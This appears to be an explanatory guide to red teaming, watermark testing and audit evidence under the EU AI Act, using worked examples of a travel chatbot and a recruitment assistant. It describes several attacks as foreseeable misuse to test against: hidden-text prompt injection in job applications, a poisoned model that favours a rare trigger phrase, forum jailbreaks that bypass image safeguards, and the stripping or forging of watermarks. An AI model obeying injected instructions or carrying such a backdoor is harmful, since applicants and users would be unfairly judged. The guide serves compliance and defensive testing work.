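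A rule that searches replies for the word "AI" would pass the reply "No, I'm not an AI", so a language model with written criteria is a better judge. The company also has to decide how to count role-play. A user who tells the chatbot to play a hotel receptionist and then asks the receptionist whether she is human may not be confused, so it seems sensible to report such cases separately.

COMPL-AI's disclosure benchmark covers only the direct question in the table, so even a perfect score would not establish whether a finished chatbot displays its notice.

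### Marking what the system produces

Article 50(2) requires both marking and detection, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can read does not comply. Before testing, the provider has to work out which outputs need a mark. In the European Commission's examples, a summary of a text needs one, but a translation does not. Removing a person from a photograph requires a mark if it changes the photograph's meaning, but removing red-eye does not. The duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions, or messages between machines that no person sees.

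The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the Content Transparency Code) describes how to mark and detect the rest. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues chaired the groups that drafted it. No single technique currently meets all the legal requirements for images, audio, video or text in a file such as a PDF, so signatories must normally use at least two layers of marking.

One layer is metadata, which is information attached to a file. It records that AI generated or altered the content and carries a digital signature, so software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since. Metadata is precise but easy to lose. For example, a screenshot of an image doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

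The other layer is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. It can survive a screenshot, but the signal is noisy, so the detector sometimes makes mistakes. The two layers compensate for each other's weaknesses.

The code allows a single layer in a few cases. A car's navigation system needs only one layer if its output cannot leave the car. Plain text, such as a chat message, has nowhere to attach metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Providers may also log outputs or keep fingerprints of them (compact descriptions that software can look up later), but neither is enough on its own.

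The Munich company can rely on a watermark that the Paris company builds into the model, and on the Paris company's test results. But it remains responsible for the chatbot's output, so it should test the finished product. The watermark may no longer be readable if the chatbot rewrites or shortens the model's text before showing it.

Signatories must offer a detection tool free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but never authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations. The tool must show, as far as technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata or from a watermark. It only has to detect the provider's own marks. Tools for detecting unmarked AI content from its general characteristics are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough when the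 code appeared in June 2026.

Deployers have their own labelling duty under Article 50(4), and a hidden mark does not satisfy it. If the travel agency advertises a hotel with a realistic AI-generated video of its rooms, the video can count as a deep fake, which needs a visible label. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. These duties concern what the travel agency publishes, so testing the Munich company's chatbot would not reveal a breach.

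### Why text needs 200 tokens

For statistical reasons, the code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) from watermarking. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

In one common watermarking design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the generator favours one half too slightly for a reader to notice. The detector, which has the key, counts how many tokens come from the favoured half. In ordinary text, about 50% should come from that half by chance, while in watermarked text the share might be 60%.

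A short text can reach 60% by luck, just as ten coin tosses often produce six heads. If each token is like an independent coin toss, an unmarked text of 50 tokens has about a 10% chance of reaching 60%. At 200 tokens the chance is about 0.3%, and at 800 around one in 100 million. But with a 60% cut-off, the detector would miss about half of the watermarked texts that average 60%. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. Real designs differ in detail, but all involve this trade-off, which is hardest for short texts.

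The code lets signatories restrict text detectors to verified experts until better methods exist, because watermarks in plain text are less reliable. The 200-token limit is also based on the state of the art in 2026, and the drafters expect it to fall.

The code therefore allows the Munich chatbot to send an 80-word reply about a refund without any mark. A long itinerary in the chat window needs a watermark, and the same itinerary as a PDF needs signed metadata too. An auditor who samples only short replies could wrongly conclude that the company marks nothing.

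### Testing marks and detectors

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. Measures 3.1 to 3.4 of the code explain what signatories have to show for each quality. The tests in the last column are examples.

| Measure | What the provider must show | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 Effectiveness | People can get a detection result and understand it | Ask a panel of users what the result means |
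| 3.2 Reliability | Low error rates on unaltered content of many kinds | Run the detector on marked and unmarked files |
| 3.3 Robustness | Detection still works after ordinary processing, and the provider has assessed deliberate attacks | Repeat the reliability test on altered copies, and have experts try to remove or forge marks |
| 3.4 Interoperability | Outsiders can use the detector alongside those of other providers | Connect an independent tool to it |

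The code gives no numerical measure of effectiveness. A detector could be right 99.9% of the time and still fail if users misread its output. For example, many people might wrongly take "No watermark found" to mean that a photograph is genuine.

To test reliability, the Paris company could use 3,000 images from its own generator and 3,000 others, including photographs and images from competing generators. It needs the second group to measure false positives, because a detector that flagged everything would find every marked image. Bontcheva and colleagues also require results for content of different sizes, lengths and subjects. A watermark may be much easier to hide in a busy street scene than in a plain logo, so an average over both could be misleading.

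To test robustness, the company repeats the measurement after common changes to the files, such as compression, cropping and screenshots. It also has to examine deliberate attacks, such as stripping a mark from a fake image or copying one onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. These attacks need different tests, because the first causes a missed detection and the second a false alarm. Signatories may bring in independent experts to red-team the marks, but the code does not require it. A standard suite of jailbreak prompts cannot replace tests of the marks, because it attacks the model's behaviour without altering the files.

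Under the code, the layers are assessed together. If metadata survives in 700 of 1,000 images and the watermark detector finds 95% of the other 300, the combined tool recognises 700 + 285 = 985 images, or 98.5%. If the same images pass through a website that removes all metadata, only the watermark remains and the figure falls to 95%. A combined score is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider also reports how many test files still had their metadata.

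Interoperability is the least developed of the four qualities. When the code appeared, only signed metadata had established standards. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a common way of sending queries or a shared detection service. Another option is a "signpost", a public signal in the content that indicates which company's detector to use.

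Signposts also reduce false alarms. If someone checks an unmarked photograph with ten companies' detectors, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is almost 10%.

### How often a positive result is right

If few of the files it checks are marked, even a good detector can be wrong about half the time when it reports a mark. The proportion of positive results that are correct depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of marked files it finds), its false-positive rate (the share of unmarked files it wrongly flags), and p, the share of checked files that carry the mark.

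share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

The share of a detector's positive results that are right depends on how many of the images carry the mark. For example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate might test 10,000 images. If 10% of them carry the mark, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 marked images and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 91% of its 1,040 positive results are right. If only 1% carry the mark, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 marked images and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so only about 49% of its positive results are right.

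Marked content may be common among the images checked by a fact-checker who submits only suspicious ones, and rarer on a website that scans every upload. If a provider advertises only "95% accuracy", both users still need the detector's false positive and false negative rates, and a realistic estimate of how common marked content is in their own material.

When few images are marked, the false-positive rate matters most. If the provider reduced it from 1% to 0.1%, about 91% of positive results would be correct even if only 1% of images were marked. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing about 3,000 unmarked images with no false positives.

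These figures apply to watermarks. A positive result from metadata is much stronger evidence, unless somebody has stolen or misused the signing key, because a valid digital signature is very unlikely to appear by accident. This difference is a good reason for the code's rule that the tool should identify the source of its result.

In the example with 10% marked images, the detector misses 50 of them, so about one in 180 of its negative results is a marked image. But the detector looks only for one provider's marks, so a negative result does not rule out that another company's generator made the image.

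### Why a provider's own tests count for now

The code sets no maximum error rate, and there is no recognised benchmark for comparing marking systems. But the duty already applies, and since 2 December 2026 it has also covered generators that were on the market before August. Providers would have no way to demonstrate compliance if a recognised benchmark were the only accepted proof.

Commitment 4 of the code temporarily accepts documented internal testing. Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. They may use internal benchmarks and industry best practice until recognised methods emerge, in particular ones that the AI Office endorses. They must also keep a description of how they implement the code and correct shortcomings that they or outsiders find.

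The provider chooses the sample files, the alterations and the pass mark, so it could test mostly large, detailed photographs, compress them only slightly and report an excellent score. Bontcheva and colleagues limit this freedom by requiring varied content and, where possible, test data that the developers did not use to build the system. Two providers could still follow these rules and publish error rates that cannot be compared.

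Outsiders can check much of this without the provider's help, more easily than they can check most other duties in the Act. Because the detector is normally free and open to the public, a journalist or researcher can generate a few hundred images, compress and crop them in ordinary ways, and see how many the tool still recognises. They can also submit their own photographs to check for false alarms. Signatories must give an authority their documentation and access to their marking and detection systems on reasoned request, so it can test more than outsiders can.

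According to Faegre Drinker, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in July 2026 that the code is adequate. Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it. The Commission expects providers that have not signed to justify their own methods, as it does under the General-Purpose AI Code. They may also receive more requests for information and access.

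### Documentation under Article 53

As a model provider, the Paris company must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, licence and acceptable uses. It must also cover how the company trained and tested the model, where the training data came from, how much computing power training took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

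The Munich company gets a shorter set, listed in Annex XII. It includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, their maximum size, and the technical requirements for building the model into a product. Under Article 53, the information must be good enough for the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own duties.

The transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code contains a Model Documentation Form that combines both sets. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. It makes gaps easier to spot, but a completed form can still contain vague or false answers.

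An auditor checks this duty mainly by reading the documentation. The file has to exist, cover the required items, match the current version of the model and agree with the company's other records. If the form gives one figure for training compute and the company's notification to the Commission gives another, at least one needs correcting, but prompting the model would not reveal the discrepancy.

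A probe is useful when the file contains a claim about behaviour that an outsider can observe. Suppose the Paris company claims in its documentation that the model watermarks all text longer than 200 tokens. The Munich company generates 200 long replies directly from the model, runs them through the Paris company's detector and gets no positive results. Either the claim is wrong, the detector is faulty, or the Munich company has connected to the model incorrectly. The Munich company can't tell which from this test alone, but it now has a precise question to ask and a good reason not to rely on the watermark yet.

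The Munich company can show that a documented attack success rate is false only by repeating the documented test on the same version of the model. If the file lists a rate of 1% and the company measures 12% with a different test or on a different version, the documented figure may still be correct.

Claims about training data are harder to check from outside. If the Paris company states that it excluded a certain publisher's books and the model reproduces several pages from one of them verbatim, the statement looks doubtful, although the passage could have come from a website that quoted the book. If the model reproduces nothing, that is no evidence that the books were absent, because models do not memorise everything they train on. Asking the model about its training data is even less helpful. Language models can give confident but wrong answers about their own training, so these answers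 should not go into an audit file as evidence for or against the documentation.

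## What testing do high-risk uses and banned practices call for?

The Act's most detailed testing rules for finished products apply to high-risk AI systems. For banned practices, testing matters mostly where the ban depends on how good a provider's safeguards are.

### When a recruitment assistant is high-risk

Suppose a recruitment firm in Vienna buys access to the Paris company's model and builds an assistant that reads job applications, scores each applicant against the job description and writes a short summary for the employer. The assistant is high-risk because Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. However, the high-risk duties begin only in December 2027. The Vienna firm is the assistant's provider, the employers who use it are deployers, and the Paris company remains the provider of the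 model.

The firm might try to claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts applications to a common format could qualify, but the assistant could not, because scoring applicants is profiling and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A firm that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it markets the system and register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but according to Cooley, a law firm, Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.

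Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk becomes a provider, even without writing any software. An employer that sets up a general office chatbot to rank all its applicants has probably changed the chatbot's purpose in this way. It is less clear whether a manager who once pastes three CVs into the same chatbot has done so. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification may settle such cases, but they were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

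The Vienna firm needs the Paris company's help to comply. The amended Article 25(4), in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the Paris company will provide. For red teaming, the agreement should at least let the Vienna firm send hostile inputs without losing its account and give it notice before the model changes. Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need such an agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

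### Limits fixed before the test

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system before placing it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as "Hidden text gets a rejected applicant onto the shortlist in fewer than 2% of cases", rather than a general claim such as "The assistant resists manipulation".

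Hidden text is a foreseeable form of misuse, since an applicant can easily add a line in white letters telling the assistant to recommend them. To test for it, the firm takes 400 applications that the assistant has rejected, adds a hidden instruction to each and counts how many now reach the shortlist. It decides in advance that the assistant passes only if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is below 2%. The assistant passes with two successful attacks, which put the upper end at 1.8%, but fails with three, which put it at 2.2%, even though three successes in 400 is a rate of only 0.75%.

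The firm also needs to score the unaltered applications a second time as a control. Some rejected applicants may reach the shortlist on the second try without hidden text, because the scores vary between runs. If two of the 400 unaltered applications do so, the hidden instructions may have had no effect.

Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, but an attack success rate does not measure it because no attacker is involved. The firm could instead submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. If the decisions differ in 30 pairs (6%) and 22 of those differences favour the man, chance is a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.6% of the time if neither sex had an advantage. The 6% rate alone might pass for random variation, so the firm's metric should include the direction of the differences as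 well as their number.

Article 9 also allows tests in real-world conditions before the system goes on sale. Under Article 60, the firm needs an approved testing plan and normally the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Such a test could show how recruiters react to the scores, which a test with synthetic applications cannot. The Omnibus extended this option from Annex III systems to AI in products under most of the Annex I laws.

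### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is how often the system gets ordinary cases right. Robustness is how well it copes with errors and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV. Cybersecurity is how well it resists people who try to change its behaviour or output. The article lists several types of attack, including poisoning, which means tampering with the training data or with a ready-made component before the developer uses it. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model err, and confidentiality attacks are attempts to extract secret information. The article also mentions "model flaws", a vague term that could cover almost any weakness an attacker exploits.

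The Act does not mention prompt injection, but hidden text in an application fits its description of an adversarial example. The table shows which results would be relevant to each part of Articles 9 and 15.

| Requirement | Relevant result for the recruitment assistant | What the firm needs besides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 9: foreseeable misuse | Share of hidden instructions that change the shortlist | A limit set beforehand, and a control |
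| Article 9: fundamental rights | Direction and number of changed decisions in paired applications | A review of the criteria and data behind the scores |
| Article 15: accuracy | Hardly any, because hostile inputs are not typical applications | Error rates on a representative sample |
| Article 15: robustness | Score changes when the same CV contains typing errors or arrives as a scan | A fallback for when the model fails |
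| Article 15: adversarial examples | Success rate of skilled attackers who adapt after each failure | Alerts, and a way to undo affected decisions |
| Article 15: confidentiality attacks | Share of attempts that reveal another applicant's data | Access controls on the database |
| Article 15: poisoning | Very little | Records of where data and components came from |

Accuracy needs its own test because the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A firm whose assistant withstands 98% of attacks cannot advertise it as 98% accurate on that basis. The assistant might resist every hidden instruction and still invent a degree in one summary out of fifty.

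Poisoning is hard to find with probes. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so it gives top marks to any application containing a certain rare phrase. The model will pass every test unless the suite happens to include that phrase. The firm learns more by checking who supplied the data and whether the files match the originals.

Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, where appropriate. An attack success rate measures only prevention. If five attacks succeed, the firm should also record how many triggered an alert and how long the shortlist took to correct. A system that stops slightly fewer attacks but detects nearly all that succeed may well be safer for applicants.

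The Omnibus lets a high-risk system count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The firm would still have to test for accuracy and robustness. An assistant that runs only as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

### One European standard so far

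The Act does not define "appropriate", and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The committee missed the first deadline in April 2025 and the extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

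| Subject | Standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Number varies between lists | In development |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The risk-management entry comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the cybersecurity entry comes from a list on Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité. In that list, prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, but in other descriptions it covers accuracy and robustness, so an auditor who finds a draft number in a compliance file should also ask for the title and date.

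Only the quality-management standard gives a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Between those dates, the Commission had to check whether the standard accurately reflected the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains.

EN 18286 changes rather little for red teaming, although the standards bodies wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for design, testing, documentation and other tasks. A firm that follows the standard can show that it tests in an orderly way, but it gets no presumption that its system is accurate or resists attack, because those requirements are in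 Article 15.

To speed up the remaining work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key drafts could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. The committee would then address comments from the consultation in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but the first edition of a standard may have weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. The process has also been criticised for secrecy. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

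Providers of general-purpose models have a longer wait for standards. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026, so the Paris company cannot yet get a presumption of conformity for its model duties.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the requirements. The Act prescribes self-assessment for recruitment systems, so the Vienna firm checks its own quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the assistant as documented. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the assistant in the EU database. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

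No outsider has to look at the firm's red-team results before the first employer uses the assistant. An authority can ask for the evidence later, but by then the assistant may have rejected thousands of people. Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that compulsory outside review of every system would be slow and expensive, and that there may not be enough qualified assessors.

Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Among the uses in Annex III, this currently applies only to biometric systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Their providers must use a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they may choose self-assessment.

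Under Annex VII, a notified body can examine the provider's test data and ask for further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. A provider that expects such a review should keep its tests in a form that others can rerun.

Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The one standard cited so far covers none of them. Unless others follow before August 2028, a manufacturer that planned to assess its own product will need a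 notified body.

The Commission is responsible for the pre-launch assessment of any system that needs an outside assessment and falls under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes that strengthen the AI Office.

### Bans that depend on safeguards

Adding emotion recognition could turn the recruitment assistant from a high-risk system into a banned one. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. If the Vienna firm started rating how nervous applicants looked in video interviews, the ratings would be illegal even if they were accurate. The only use of a test would be to help reveal the feature, for example by showing that the same answers got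 a lower score when the speaker sounded tense.

The two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 work differently, because whether they apply to most image generators depends on the quality of the safeguards. One ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented to it. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material. Neither was in the Commission's original proposal. The Council added them in March 2026, and Parliament proposed its own ban on non-consensual intimate content, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley points out that systems already on the market get no exemption.

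A provider breaks the rules if it markets a system intended to make such material. It also does so if three things are true of a system with another purpose:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works.
- A user can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

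A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system in order to make such material. If a graphic designer uses a poorly protected generator to make holiday posters, the provider is responsible for the missing safeguards.

Recital 12 of the Omnibus gives examples of safeguards. During development, a provider can remove harmful material from the training data and train the model to refuse. Once the product is running, the provider can filter requests and outputs, restrict certain uses, detect abuse, let people report harmful content, and act on those reports. A service meant for lawful intimate content also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown.

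Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. It sets no numerical limit. Safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a provider should test them against the methods that ordinary users share. Copying a jailbreak from a forum is not a significant technical modification, though retraining a downloaded model probably is. Corrective action also matters, because a provider with excellent test results could still break the ban later if it ignored reports that users had bypassed its safeguards.

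A nudity classifier used as the judge in such a test does not measure how often the product makes banned images. The ban on intimate images excludes unrealistic depictions, images of people who cannot be identified, and images to which the person has consented, and the classifier cannot detect consent. Its score may show how well the product follows the company's own content policy.

### Testing when the output may be a crime

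The ban on intimate material does not cover images made with the subject's consent, so a provider can arrange controlled tests with informed adult volunteers if it follows data protection law. But consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, and producing or possessing the output can itself be a crime.

The ban on child sexual abuse material allows red teaming only where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to criminalise conduct involving such material when it is committed without legal justification. Recital 13 of the Omnibus does not create a defence where national law has none, and the Omnibus does not create an EU-wide licence for testers. A company that runs tests in one country and stores the results in another may need a defence in both.

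The Act's general testing schemes do not solve the problem. Real-world tests under Article 60 remain subject to the bans in Article 5. A company in a regulatory sandbox can avoid fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it can still face criminal prosecution. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this purpose. A British authorisation would not by itself be a defence in an EU country.

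Without clear legal permission, a provider has to rely on indirect checks:

- **Training data.** Specialist organisations keep digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A provider can compare its data with them without anybody viewing the images, though this finds only material that somebody has already identified.
- **Request filters.** The provider can test a filter while the image generator is disconnected, so that no image can result. Some countries also criminalise written material, so even this test needs legal advice first.
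- **Wider restrictions.** A service that blocks all sexual content can test that rule with lawful material about fictional adults. Failures there are a warning, but good results do not prove that the filter recognises every illegal request.
- **Records from use.** Abuse reports, blocked accounts and the time taken to fix a weakness show how the safeguards perform in practice.

None of these checks shows what the complete system would produce, even though the provider's safeguards must "demonstrably" work. An auditor should not expect an attack success rate for this ban, and should be suspicious of a company that offers one without explaining its legal basis. The auditor can more reasonably ask for evidence on each safeguard and the legal advice explaining why the company did or did not test directly.

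Ordinary red teaming of an image generator can also produce illegal material by accident. Because automated suites normally store every output, the test log could then be illegal to possess or share. Before the first run, the provider should agree with its lawyers when the test software must stop, who may have access to the log, and which authority to contact.

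## What evidence should a provider be able to show an auditor?

An auditor is anyone who examines a company's evidence and reaches their own conclusion about whether the company meets its duties. The AI Act does not define the term "auditor", and five kinds of people or bodies can fill the role. Auditors check claims, including claims that rest on tests an evaluator has run on a model or system. One organisation can fill both roles.

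| Auditor | When it looks | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Whenever the company decides, and before launch for most high-risk systems | It works for the company it is checking |
| Hired external evaluator | When the company hires one, which the General-Purpose AI Code normally requires for the most capable models | It sees what the contract allows |
| Notified body | Before launch, for some biometric systems and regulated products | It covers few generative systems |
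| Market surveillance authority | Usually once a system is on the market | It supervises systems, not models |
| AI Office | Usually once a model, or a system under its supervision, is on the market | It relies largely on what providers document |

The Act does not generally require third-party audits of generative AI, so the Munich company can launch its travel chatbot without any outsider reading its test results. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, makes very large online platforms pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The external evaluators required by the General-Purpose AI Code test a model for particular risks, but they do not certify that its provider complies with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, signatories must also make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. An internal audit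 function can support that person, with outside help "as appropriate".

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that internal audit alone depends too much on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can detect cherry-picked results. The third and fourth levels, meant to withstand most or all deliberate deception, were not yet feasible in January 2026. They very roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. Few companies the size of the Munich one would pay that voluntarily, so its own records will often be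 the only evidence about its chatbot.

### What each set of rules requires

The Act and its two codes require four main kinds of record.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains about testing | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex XI documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | How the provider tested the model and with what results; for systemic risk, also evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and adversarial testing | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
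| Annex IV documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | Procedures, test data, metrics, logs, and dated and signed reports | National authorities, and the notified body if there is one |
| Model Report | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | All relevant results, methods, random samples and the reasons for proceeding | AI Office, normally by launch |
| Compliance file under the Content Transparency Code | Signatories that provide generative systems | A high-level account of how they carry out the code's measures | Market surveillance authorities, on reasoned request |

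For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires a description of adversarial testing but does not mention logs. A provider could therefore describe its red teaming accurately and in detail without handing over any of the model's replies.

Point 2(g) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* covers "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The date helps an auditor check whether the test came before the launch, and the signature identifies someone who can answer questions about it. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system and describe the changes it has made over the system's lifetime. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a guide to what this documentation should contain and how to keep it. Small companies can use a simplified form, which the Omnibus extends to small mid-caps, according to the European Commission.

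The compliance file for marking contains the least documentation of the four. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories to test their marks and report on performance, but under Measure 4.4 they promise authorities only the high-level account. A signatory that relies on internal testing to demonstrate compliance will still have to produce the results, because authorities can review that testing.

Providers of high-risk systems must keep their documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code must keep theirs for at least ten. A chatbot that changes every three months would go through about 40 versions in that time. A test report that identifies the system only as "our chatbot" would soon be useless, because an auditor couldn't tell which version was tested.

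### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report has the most detailed evidence rules. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give the report to the AI Office unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report that includes the reasons for proceeding.

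Under Measure 7.3, the company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The company decides which results are relevant, so an auditor should ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and the reason for leaving any out. For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

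Public reports on 2025 models show why these details matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons was unfair to the experts because they had taken a harder version of the test.

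In the other example, the scoring method hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what the tasks looked like and whether the judge's verdicts made sense, but five samples are too few to check a low failure rate. If 2% of replies are failures, the chance that five random samples include one is about 10%. It takes 149 samples to raise that chance to 95%, and the AI Office can ask for more than five. Five samples are more likely to reveal a poor judge. If one verdict in five is wrong, they will include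 a wrong verdict about two times in three. The company must also include any transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk, even if random selection would have missed it.

Signatories must include available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers control publication of their findings, and signatories do not have to endorse those findings. Signatories must explain why they chose their evaluators or, if they used none, why an exemption applied. They must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, or the evaluators can send that information directly to the AI Office, so that a signatory cannot present three days of limited access as a thorough review.

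The company must explain why, given this evidence, it decided to launch. It must justify accepting the risks, state its safety margins and describe how it reached the decision, including whether the external evaluators influenced it. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to the risks of the fully elicited model, which shows how much the decision depends on the safeguards. Suppose the Paris company's external evaluators found a working jailbreak a week before launch. A good report would include the finding, what the company did about it and why it still launched.

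Public reporting fell well short of this standard in spring 2025, a few months before the model duties began. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) to three reports, and seven of the 23 criteria they summarised were not met by any report. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The checklist also covers how long the company had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreement about what they meant. The Model Report rules do not expressly require either, but an auditor should ask for both.

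### A record for ten failures in 500 attempts

For smaller products, the rules give much less detail about what a test record should look like. The Munich company's test, in which the judge flagged 10 of 500 replies, shows what a complete record could contain. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry | The auditor's question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal clause | Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law; Article 15 of the AI Act only if the chatbot becomes high-risk | Which duty does the result concern? |
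| Claim tested | A customer cannot get another traveller's booking by asking for it. Limit set on 2 November: the upper end of the 95% interval must be below 1% | What result would have proved the company wrong? |
| Model and system version | Paris model, fixed version of 1 October 2026; chatbot build 2.7 | Is this the product that customers use? |
| System prompt | Version 18 of the standing instructions, full text attached | What instructions did the model have? |
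| Suite version | Inspect 0.3.287; the company's list of 100 wordings, version 3; single messages in German and English | What did the testers try? |
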